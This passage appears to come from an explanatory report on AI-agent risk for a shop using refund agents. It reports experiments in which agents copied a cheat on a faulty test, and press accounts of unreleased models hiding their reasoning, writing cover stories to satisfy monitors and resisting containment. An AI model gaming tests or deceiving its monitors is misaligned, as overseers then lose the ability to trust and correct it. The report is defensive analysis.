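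Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary office work. The habit also faded in some conditions. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39 per cent of the time, not much more than the 32 per cent among agents that had never seen a cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

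Suppose the shop runs ten refund agents that can read one another's records. If one starts issuing refunds without a receipt and the payment system accepts them, the others might soon copy it. Each agent would still be held to its $50 limit, and a daily limit on all their refunds together would cap the total loss. The shop also shouldn't count on nine honest agents to make up for a bad one. The simple arithmetic of layered safeguards assumes that they fail independently, and agents that read the same records don't.

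### Models that customers can't yet use

AISI, Vaid and the others tested models that developers had released or at least announced, but the developers have stronger ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release these models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

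One of their fears is that monitoring could fail. According to the sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it. A cover story could keep OpenAI's monitor from raising the alarm, and then it would hardly matter how quickly the company can stop a job.

OpenAI, which had already paused some of its training in the autumn, replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson, whose emphasis differed from Garman's, said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

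The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't describe the tests or give failure rates. It's therefore impossible to tell how much of the trouble came from the models' abilities and how much from weak containment, which contributed to OpenAI's earlier escapes. But some of the sources have direct knowledge of models that few outsiders have been able to test, and neither company disputed in its reply that the models have been hard to contain.

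Nothing in the report suggests that the shop's $50 limit will fail this month. The shop can't rent these models, and it doesn't need one to handle complaints about kettles. The risk comes later, when a supplier offers a stronger model and the shop puts it into the same agent, behind controls tested with the old one. Zero Energy's defences also worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. A shop that follows Garman's advice on stress tests should repeat them whenever it changes the model, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.
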